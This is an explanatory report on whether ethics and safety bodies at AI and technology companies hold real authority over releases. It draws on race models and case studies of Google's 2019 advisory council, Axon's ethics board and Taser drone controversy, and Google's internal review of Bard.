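# Do ethics and safety bodies at AI companies have real authority over what the companies release?

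## What authority means for an ethics body, and why competition tests it

AI companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Microsoft and Meta, have set up groups to judge whether their work is ethical or safe. This report calls any such group a governance body, whether it sits inside the company or outside it. Some are panels of outside experts that meet a few times a year, some are teams of employees, and a few are separate legal entities with a say in who runs the company. Companies tend to present these bodies as a counterweight to commercial pressure. When there is little competitive pressure, it is hard to tell whether they are, because a body that agrees with management looks much like one that management ignores. The difference becomes visible when a rival is about to launch a product and the body wants its own company to wait.

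### Kinds of body and kinds of power

The loosest arrangement is an outside advisory council of academics, campaigners or former officials. The company can usually ignore the council's advice without breaking any rule. An internal ethics team consists of employees who review products for problems such as bias or invasion of privacy. An internal safety group tests the models underneath the products, for example to see whether a new one could help somebody build a weapon. A board committee consists of company directors, who can give orders to management. A controlling nonprofit or trust has the right to choose some or all of the company's directors.

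Several AI companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. PBC is a legal status and doesn't create an additional body within the company. The directors can put safety ahead of profit in a given decision, but nobody has the job of making them do it.

The powers of these bodies run from weak to strong. A body with only the right to be informed sees test results or launch plans but can do little except comment on them. If it has the right to advise, management must also listen to it. A body that can delay a release, say because a launch must wait for its review, has some leverage over management, since a few weeks can matter a great deal in a close race. A body with a veto can stop a release or project altogether. The power to appoint and remove directors ranks highest, since directors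 choose the chief executive and can overturn nearly any decision below them. But this power is poorly suited to stopping a single product on short notice, and using it can provoke a fight over the whole company. That happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days.

All of these are forms of formal authority, the power a body holds on paper in a charter, contract, policy or law. Operational authority is the power to change what the company does, and the evidence for it is a decision that would have gone the other way without the body. A body can have one without the other even when everybody follows the rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how. In its model, a subordinate proposes projects and a superior may overrule any of them. The superior has probability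 E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one approves the subordinate's proposal, because on her own she might pick something worse. So the subordinate gets his way when he is informed and she is not, which has probability (1 − E) × e, although he has no right to decide anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product team is the subordinate and knows its projects 90 percent of the time, and that a safety committee with a veto is the superior. If the committee informs itself in 60 percent of cases, the team's choice passes unexamined in 36 percent (90 percent of the remaining 40). If a tight deadline cuts the committee's figure to 20 percent, the team's share doubles to 72 percent, even though the charter hasn't changed. Aghion and Tirole list urgency and overload among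 the factors that move real control down the hierarchy. But their result depends on the superior expecting the subordinate's favourite project to benefit her on average. A committee that treats a launch as harmful until shown otherwise would refuse when it lacked information, so it matters a good deal whether the rules allow or block a launch by default.

To judge an actual ethics body, one has to know what power it had on paper, whether it ever used that power against the company's commercial interest, and whether the body and its power survived afterward. Survival matters because if management can withdraw a power after its first use, the body holds it only with management's permission. This test can miss cases where managers quietly drop a risky plan because they expect a veto. The body has then changed what the company does, but there may be no record of it.

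### Binding a company

How far an ethics body's decisions can legally bind a company depends mostly on whether the body is inside or outside the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains that an outside board can be a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit. The company can then agree by contract to follow the board's decisions and to pay a penalty if it does not. Even then, the board cannot force the company to obey, and a company that launches against a binding decision is liable only for breach of contract. The paper also mentions a possible clause that would let the company's directors override the board by reaching the same voting majority.

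"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" describes legally binding decisions as "very difficult, if not impossible" for an internal board. Its members are employees, senior management can disband it, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have less protection than those on an outside board. But an internal board has better information, because its members know colleagues across the company and understand how it works. An outside board depends on public sources and on whatever the company sends, which may arrive late or with the important part deep inside a long document. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the outside board is more likely to have formal authority, the right to decide, but less likely to know enough to use it.

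A board without binding powers can still influence a company. It can publish its decisions and hope for a public outcry, and its members can resign in protest. Employees who agree with the board can also threaten to leave, which may worry a company that struggles to hire.

A company can benefit from being bound by an ethics board, since a promise it cannot easily break is more believable and may make the company look more responsible. Schuett and colleagues nonetheless expect many companies to oppose a binding board, mainly because it would reduce the company's own power, and they add that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. They did not survey companies, but their expectation fitted the record in 2023. The only ethics board they could name with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

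A safety framework is a company's published policy saying which model capabilities require which safeguards before development or release continues. It is a commitment, whether or not anyone outside the company can enforce it. Somebody has to apply the framework, but the texts are vague about who. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for describing how the company makes go/no-go decisions, yet the researchers found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Most companies also used wording like "may consider" for steps as drastic as pausing development.

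The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received the top mark for an advisory committee, 90 percent. It assesses dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so a committee can evidently earn that mark with only the power to recommend. The scores are based on what companies had written down by 2025, and a company may do more or less in practice.

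### Two firms and one review

A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it. The commitment problem is the difficulty of keeping a promise once doing so goes against the promiser's interests. A hypothetical example with two firms shows how competition creates this problem.

Each firm has a product nearly ready and can either put it through a safety review or skip the review and launch sooner. If one firm launches first, it earns 10 and the other earns 4. If they launch at the same time, each earns 7. Skipping the review costs a firm 2, perhaps in later repairs and complaints. So if both review, each gets 7. If both skip, they also launch together, but each loses 2 and gets 5. If only one skips, it gets 10 − 2 = 8 and the other gets 4.

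| What one firm earns | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| The firm reviews | 7 | 4 |
| The firm skips | 8 | 5 |

In either column, a firm gets 1 more by skipping the review than by doing it. Each firm therefore skips, no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 5 instead of the 7 they would get if both reviewed. This happens even if both managers honestly say beforehand that they would rather everybody reviewed.

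If skipping review carries a penalty p, a firm whose rival reviews gets 8 − p by skipping and 7 by reviewing. A firm whose rival skips gets 5 − p by skipping and 4 by reviewing. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes reviewing the better choice whatever the rival does, so no firm skips and the penalty is never imposed.

The outcome depends heavily on which firms face the penalty. Suppose only one firm has bound itself to review, for example by a contract with an outside ethics board. Its rival still skips review because it prefers 8 to 7, so the bound firm ends up with 4 instead of the 5 it would have had without the contract. A company that gives its own ethics body a real veto while its competitors do nothing is in roughly this position. This seems to explain corporate reluctance at least as well as a simple wish to hold on to power.

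The example leaves out several things that could matter more than what it includes. One is harm to outsiders, which would make skipping review worse for the world but wouldn't change what either firm does. Reputation could change what they do. If a firm expects to lose more than 1 in public trust or departing staff by skipping review, that penalty is already enough to deter it. Customers who pay more than 1 extra for a reviewed product have the same effect. The payoffs in the table are made up, so they can't show whether these effects are that large in the AI business.

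The firms' incentives change if an accident would hurt the whole industry. Suppose both firms lose a further 2 as soon as either one skips review. A lone skipper now gets 6, less than the 7 from reviewing, but a firm whose rival skips anyway gets 3 by skipping and only 2 by reviewing. Each firm therefore wants to review as long as the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a much fuller model, where advancing the technology creates a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, firms would stop if and only if their rivals stop, and if they cannot observe each other well, they fall into a war of attrition. Under those conditions, being able to check on a rival might achieve what requires a fine in the simpler game.

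### A race with many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of such a race, predates the current companies' safety frameworks. In the model, n teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

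When n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that slightly reduces its safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. The reduction also adds a risk of disaster, but this matters only when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. More teams means less safety, because each team expects to lose most of the time and so has less to lose by being reckless.

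Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two further cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

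Information raises the risk because it shows teams when they would gain by being reckless. A team that knows it is weak compensates by dropping precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is more dangerous. Teams with no information are safest in every version, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. This reduction is small for at least some values. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

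It is unclear how much of this applies to real companies, which watch each other and adjust. The teams in the model choose their safety level only once, a simplification that both *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Racing to Ruin* point out. The finding on information is less certain, because *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states developing a dangerous military technology, also allows for rivals to learn that they are far apart and compete less.

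The finding on the number of competitors has held up better in newer work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided the industry's total risk at a given pace stays the same. Gan fitted the model so that three competing labs get through the period in 18 months, a figure taken from a published scenario. The result is that a common rule on research effort would stretch the period to 69 months.

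Gan also considers a lab that slows down alone. Its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety it would get from a rule for everyone. This is slightly better than the two-firm example, where the rival does not slow at all. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan says the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, which in the two-firm example is equivalent to a promise from both firms with p set at zero.

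These are all models, and people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a small version of the race. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

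In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, players were more likely to make an Unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but the evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Individuals playing a game are very different from companies with boards and investors, so the experiment lends modest support to the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals.

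### Weak bodies without a race

An ethics body can also lack influence when there is no competition. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because society considers them proper, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But these formal rules often conflict with what daily work requires. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means they keep the formal structure for appearance, make daily decisions without it, and avoid checking closely whether the two match. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. On their account, this works without cynicism because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

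Meyer and Rowan's main examples are schools, hospitals and public agencies, but their argument may extend to AI companies in a fierce market, because they observe that firms under market pressure also build in units "whose relation to production is obscure". An ethics team is close to that description, since a company can see within days whether a product sells but has no comparable figure for harm that a review prevented.

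If competition is what weakens an ethics body, the body should have some influence in calm periods, lose it as a rival's launch approaches, and regain it under a law that binds all competitors. If the cause is decoupling, the body had no influence to lose, and a new law may mostly produce more committees. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes this effect for AI ethics committees, with regulatory pressure expanding the visible structures without a matching gain in control. It presents this as a proposition to test and offers no data for it.

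For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They contacted more than 150, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other worries, so the sample is hardly neutral. Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". A director at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms said he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

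Ali and colleagues interpret this as decoupling, and much of the evidence fits. But the interviewees also repeatedly mentioned launch deadlines, which leadership set to beat investors' expectations. Those deadlines are commercial pressure even if no particular competitor was about to launch, so decoupling and competition are hard to separate in practice as explanations. Ethics staff sometimes got products changed by making friends on product teams and learning whose opinions mattered there. This gave them some operational authority without formal authority, but it was fragile because frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. One interviewee said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product.

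## Outside advisory boards: Google in 2019 and Axon in 2022

Google and Axon, an American maker of police equipment and software, both recruited outside advisory boards but gave them no power to make decisions. Outside advisers also cannot talk to product teams every day, as the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed could. Google closed its council within days. Axon's board worked for four years, so it is a much better test of what a board can achieve through advice alone.

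### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on March 26, 2019. The council was to discuss hard cases, such as face recognition, that arose under the AI Principles, an ethical charter for research and products that Google had published the previous June. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the eight members would serve for the rest of the year and meet four times, starting in April, and that Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The members included the behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state.

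The council ran into trouble over the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics said she had shown prejudice against LGBT people and immigrants (Wade and Yokoi, 2022). By April 1, almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry had signed a letter against the council's makeup, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). On April 4, Walker added a note to the original announcement saying that "in the current environment" the council "can't function as we wanted", so Google was ending it and "going back to the drawing board". He did not explain what about the environment had made the council unworkable.

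Had the council survived, it could have formed its own views but decided little else. Its members might have chosen their own topics, since Walker said at the launch that he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set" (ITPro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*). But the council's founding document described its job as providing "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work" (Google, 2019). Walker's announcement did not oblige Google to show members a product before launch, follow their recommendations or reply to them. Four meetings in a year would also have suited broad questions better than a launch decision with a deadline. The letter's signatories had no formal authority either, but they appear to have changed Google's plans in about a week.

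### DeepMind's ethics board

A much stronger body may already have existed at Google. When the company bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an ethics board, and the magazine *1843* reported some details years later. According to the magazine's anonymous source, whose account 9to5Google summarised, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The contract reportedly gave the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, that DeepMind might create. If this is right, the board had broad formal authority over a technology that did not exist, and perhaps none over the products Google was selling.

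Google never said who sat on the older board, though DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be members. The day after the ATEAC announcement, Shead (2019) reported in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* that the older board was still a mystery. Without a public list of members or decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether it ever did anything.

DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure. According to The Verge's 2021 summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, its founders suggested something like a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google, which was covering DeepMind's large losses, called off the talks. DeepMind told its staff about this in April 2021, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.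 The long negotiation suggests that DeepMind's leaders did not think the 2014 contract protected them enough.

The sale's condition on military use seems to have failed too. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), a commentary on DeepMind's chief executive, contrasts that condition with Google's later agreement to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, who had tried to prevent the agreement, resigned.

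### How Axon's board worked

Axon, which called itself Taser until 2017, makes the electric-shock weapons that about 94 percent of American policing agencies use. It also sells body cameras and the software that stores their footage. Axon created its AI ethics board in April 2018. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's purpose was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products".

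The board had eleven members at the time, with backgrounds in computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. Axon picked the first members, and the board suggested later ones. The board met twice a year, usually for two days, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, which some declined or gave to charity. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, drew up agendas and drafted material for the board. The project's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member and later became chair.

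Axon also promised in writing to give board members a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any technology it was considering that might carry substantial ethical risks. It promised to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Members signed non-disclosure agreements that let them discuss a product only after Axon had made it public, so any product Axon dropped stayed secret.

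In 2019 the members of Axon's board wrote that the company had never refused them information. Schuett and colleagues expected outside boards to be short of information, but Axon's was well informed. Its weakness was that it had no formal authority. Still, Axon's presentations took up much of the first two meetings, and the board once learned about a product only shortly before it had to discuss it. Most of the civil rights advocates whom Axon invited refused to join, some because of the non-disclosure agreements. In April 2018, more than 40 advocacy groups wrote to the board, urging it to treat real-time face recognition on body cameras as unethical regardless of safeguards.

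### Advice on face recognition

When Smith launched Axon's board, he described face recognition as "under active consideration", as the magazine Reason noted. The board set up a subcommittee and studied three uses that it considered less controversial than most: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people, and spotting a few suspects on a "most wanted" list. All three proved harder than they looked. For the licence check, for instance, the board considered requiring the driver's consent, but people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

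Another objection was that face recognition can be very accurate on a clear, still picture but do badly on footage from a moving camera in poor light. It also made more errors with women, young people and people of colour. In June 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board therefore recommended that Axon commit not to develop face-matching products, either for body cameras or for its evidence software.

Smith replied that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software*. His promise was narrower than the board's recommendation, and Axon continued its research, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

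It is unclear how much the board changed here. Ten months before the report, Smith had told investors that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon had also told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. The board probably turned Smith's hesitation into a public promise rather than stopping a launch. That promise still had some value because police agencies wanted the feature.

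Two less famous cases offer better evidence of operational authority. Board members later said the board had led Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon also changed its plans for licence plate readers after the board raised concerns, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Much of this evidence comes from board members, who had reason to overrate their influence. But they repeated the claims about the social media tool and face recognition while resigning in anger, when they had little reason to make Axon look good.

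### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser then reached 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person further away often used guns. A drone could bring the less deadly weapon within range. The nine members who later resigned described what followed in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written with the Policing Project.

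The board reviewed the idea for more than a year. It considered only the use it found most persuasive, a small pilot in which police would fly the drone when approaching someone would endanger an officer. Members designed the safest pilot they could, then voted on whether it should happen. In their design, the Taser could not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the shot was lawful, police needed permission from legislators, and Axon could disable the drones of an agency that misused them.

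Some members wondered whether Tasers reduce violence, so Axon paid for a literature review, which found only three studies of cause and effect. In Chicago, force of all kinds rose by 10 percent after officers got Tasers, and they did not use guns less, though force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23 percent more often, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. Officers in Las Vegas replaced more serious force with Tasers, but this was in a training exercise with no real danger.

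In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, even with every safeguard. Friedman told The Record that everyone understood the appeal of a weapon that might save lives. But the majority did not trust the standards of some 18,000 American police agencies. The four in favour included Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser, and, according to Smith, the board's former police chiefs.

On May 24 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Members had never examined the use of drones in schools and had not yet explained their vote to Axon. Friedman repeatedly asked the company to hold off.

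Smith announced the plan anyway on June 2. Axon would place drones in schools and other public buildings, and a remote operator could fire a Taser at someone up to 40 feet away. The press release mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in. Jordan-McBride had voted for the pilot but called the new plan "fanciful".

Smith argued in his defence that the drone was still an idea and that the board would have a say before it became a product. This is a weak answer to the charge that Axon broke its promise, because the company had promised a discussion when it was *considering* a risky technology, and two days' notice of a public announcement left little to discuss.

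Smith also explained online why the board could not overrule him. He wrote that he wanted it to supply "police-skeptical view points", and that if it had governing rights he would have to add more members with "pro-public safety views", which would defeat its purpose. This argument has some merit, because a company may be willing to invite its critics only because they cannot stop it. If so, boards whose members are more independent may tend to have less power.

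On Sunday, June 5, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that nine of the board's twelve members, including him, were resigning. Smith then said that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine explained their decision the next day in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), which the Policing Project published. They wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But this time, they wrote, the company had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

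### What Axon did next

The pause did not end the project. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with drone companies, while Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were a long way off. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesman said the armed drone was still in Axon's "R&D pipeline" but not for sale, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A shareholder proposal to discontinue the project received only 13.67 percent of votes, according to PRI, an investor network.

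Axon's drone business has since grown in other directions. Dronelife (2025) reported that by April 2025 Axon was offering Sky-Hero's indoor drones to American police to look inside buildings before officers enter. In May 2026 an Axon executive described defence against hostile drones as the company's "major bet" in the drone market, according to Barchart's *Axon Enterprise Touts AI, Drone Growth*. Critical Communications Review (2026) reported in August that the business had passed $100 million in quarterly revenue for the first time. Better opportunities elsewhere may therefore have held back the armed drone as much as the resignations did.

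The ethics board disbanded soon after the nine left. In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon says the council is independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports were no longer there either. Axon did not directly say whether the new council was advising on the armed drone.

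Axon's promise on face recognition lasted three years longer than the board. In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon was resuming its evaluation of the technology. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it that month with up to 50 officers, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Friedman told the Associated Press he was concerned about the lack of public debate, testing and expert vetting.

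The old board had wanted much better accuracy, equal performance across groups of people, and an open democratic decision before any community adopted the technology. It had not demanded a permanent ban. Six years of technical progress might help Axon with accuracy and bias. But Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported that, according to Alberta's privacy commissioner, Edmonton's police had failed to get approval for the trial. That is hard to reconcile with the board's demand for an open decision.

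### Resignation as a power

Google's council and Axon's board had equally little formal authority, but Axon's board influenced several products because it had time, detailed information and regular access to the chief executive. It lost that influence over a project Smith cared about deeply. He had imagined a Taser drone stopping a shooting in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, and Friedman called the idea "one of his dreams". A chief executive's conviction and a shocking news event were enough to defeat the board, with no sign that a competitor was about to launch something similar.

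The members arguably still had the power to resign in public. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* (2022) credits them in its title with stopping the project, and the timing gives this some support. An 8–4 vote and two days of pleading had not stopped the announcement, but Smith paused the project on the day the resignations became news. However, he had also faced a wave of criticism since Thursday. EFF (2022), whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine who resigned, thanked members of the public who had spoken out as well as the board. The resignations probably mattered by adding to an existing outcry, and they led only to a pause.

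This power also depended on Axon's decision to announce the drone. If Axon had quietly gone ahead with the police pilot, all nine could have resigned, but their non-disclosure agreements would have prevented them from telling the public what was wrong with it. They could also resign only once, because they then lost access to Axon's plans and the company could replace them with a council of its own design. Members can threaten to resign repeatedly, but the threat works only while management believes it and cares about the consequences.

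A company can give its advisers a little more leverage without giving them a veto. At the drug company Merck, management must explain in writing whenever it rejects the advice of its digital ethics panel, according to Wade and Yokoi. Under such a rule, Smith could still have announced the drone, but he would have had to hear and answer the board's reasons, which it had not yet had a chance to give on June 2.

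## Ethics staff at Google and Microsoft during the chatbot race

Axon's chief executive overrode the company's advisers without pressure from a rival. Ethics staff at Google and Microsoft had a harder task because they also faced competitive pressure after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. As employees, they could see products well before launch, but the managers who wanted to launch also controlled their jobs. Within four months, both companies had released chatbots despite written warnings from staff.

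### Google's reviews before ChatGPT

Google's AI Principles of 2018 set out general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed four kinds of application the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, checked projects against the Principles. Google also had an Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members included research and safety executives.

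Ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, according to two of the 18 current and former workers Bloomberg interviewed for an article that Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research on delicate subjects such as biometrics or children. Google also scored products on launch readiness in several categories, including child safety and "fairness", its term for reducing bias.

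Compulsory review sometimes cost Google business. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google Cloud had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat racial and gender biases. Google also withheld Meena, a chatbot it had announced in 2020, from the public. The company considered it too risky, according to three people cited in a New York Times article that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

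The lending decision is fairly good evidence of operational authority. The Meena decision is harder to credit to ethics staff, because executives also had commercial reasons to wait. Google dominated search, and a chatbot that made things up could have damaged that business. Still, Bloomberg reported that Google's engineers tended to cite the company's public commitment to ethics to explain why it was slow to release AI products.

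Google's control over research papers also affected its ethics researchers. In 2020 it blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper warned that these models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021. Bloomberg and the Times wrote that Google had pushed them out. Google said Gebru had resigned and accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account.

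In January 2022 Google refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper arguing that the biggest models pose unusual security and privacy risks. He released it through the university where he also worked, and resigned from Google the following year. Google could refuse to approve a paper about the dangers of language models, even though a product built on one might never need an ethics review.

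After Gebru's departure, Google centralised its responsible AI teams, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. The teams' new head, Marian Croak, promised to double the number of ethics staff. But one former employee told Bloomberg that managers routinely discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work". Several ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues also cited Gebru as proof of what could happen to people who spoke up.

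### How Google approved Bard

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. They also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing harms, according to a New York Times report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). At about the same time, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its own approvals.

Kent Walker, who had launched and closed Google's external council in 2019, met the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council. He told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track projects. The Times reviewed a recording in which Gennai, who attended, described the meeting to her staff. She summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives told Walker that they would maintain safety standards.

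That December Gennai, who headed the review group, also told its members that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but for fairness "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch. Her reviewers reported on Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, about three months later.

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft planned to unveil a chatbot in its Bing search engine, according to Search Engine Land. After that, a long delay would have embarrassed Google publicly. Employees who tried Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash and that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal note that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

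In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead. She said she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, since she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders approved a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers, and Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

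The reviewers had no veto on either account. By Gennai's account, they lost even the right to advise against a launch once Google had called it an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders had chosen that word because the public might forgive an experiment's shortcomings.

It is less clear whether the edited document affected the outcome. If the Times's sources are right, the leaders received a risk evaluation that was missing its most important conclusion, and may have approved Bard without knowing that two specialists wanted to block it. But they might well have approved it anyway, given Pichai's priorities and how widely the complaints had already circulated.

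Google told the Times that it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. If so, the reviewers influenced the form of the launch, though apparently not its timing. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Google held back Meena in 2020 but released Bard three years later, which suggests that competition weakened its caution. This difference would be harder to explain if the reviews had only ever been for show. But the reviews were voluntary, which was a weakness from the start, and the race may only have exposed it.

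### Google's Principles and reviewers after Bard

The Responsible Innovation group continued through 2023, when it had about 30 people and conducted more than 500 reviews, including one of Bard, according to Best of AI's summary of a later report on the group. That count doesn't measure how many reviews changed a product. In early 2024 Gennai left the group, and Google moved 90 percent of its members to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

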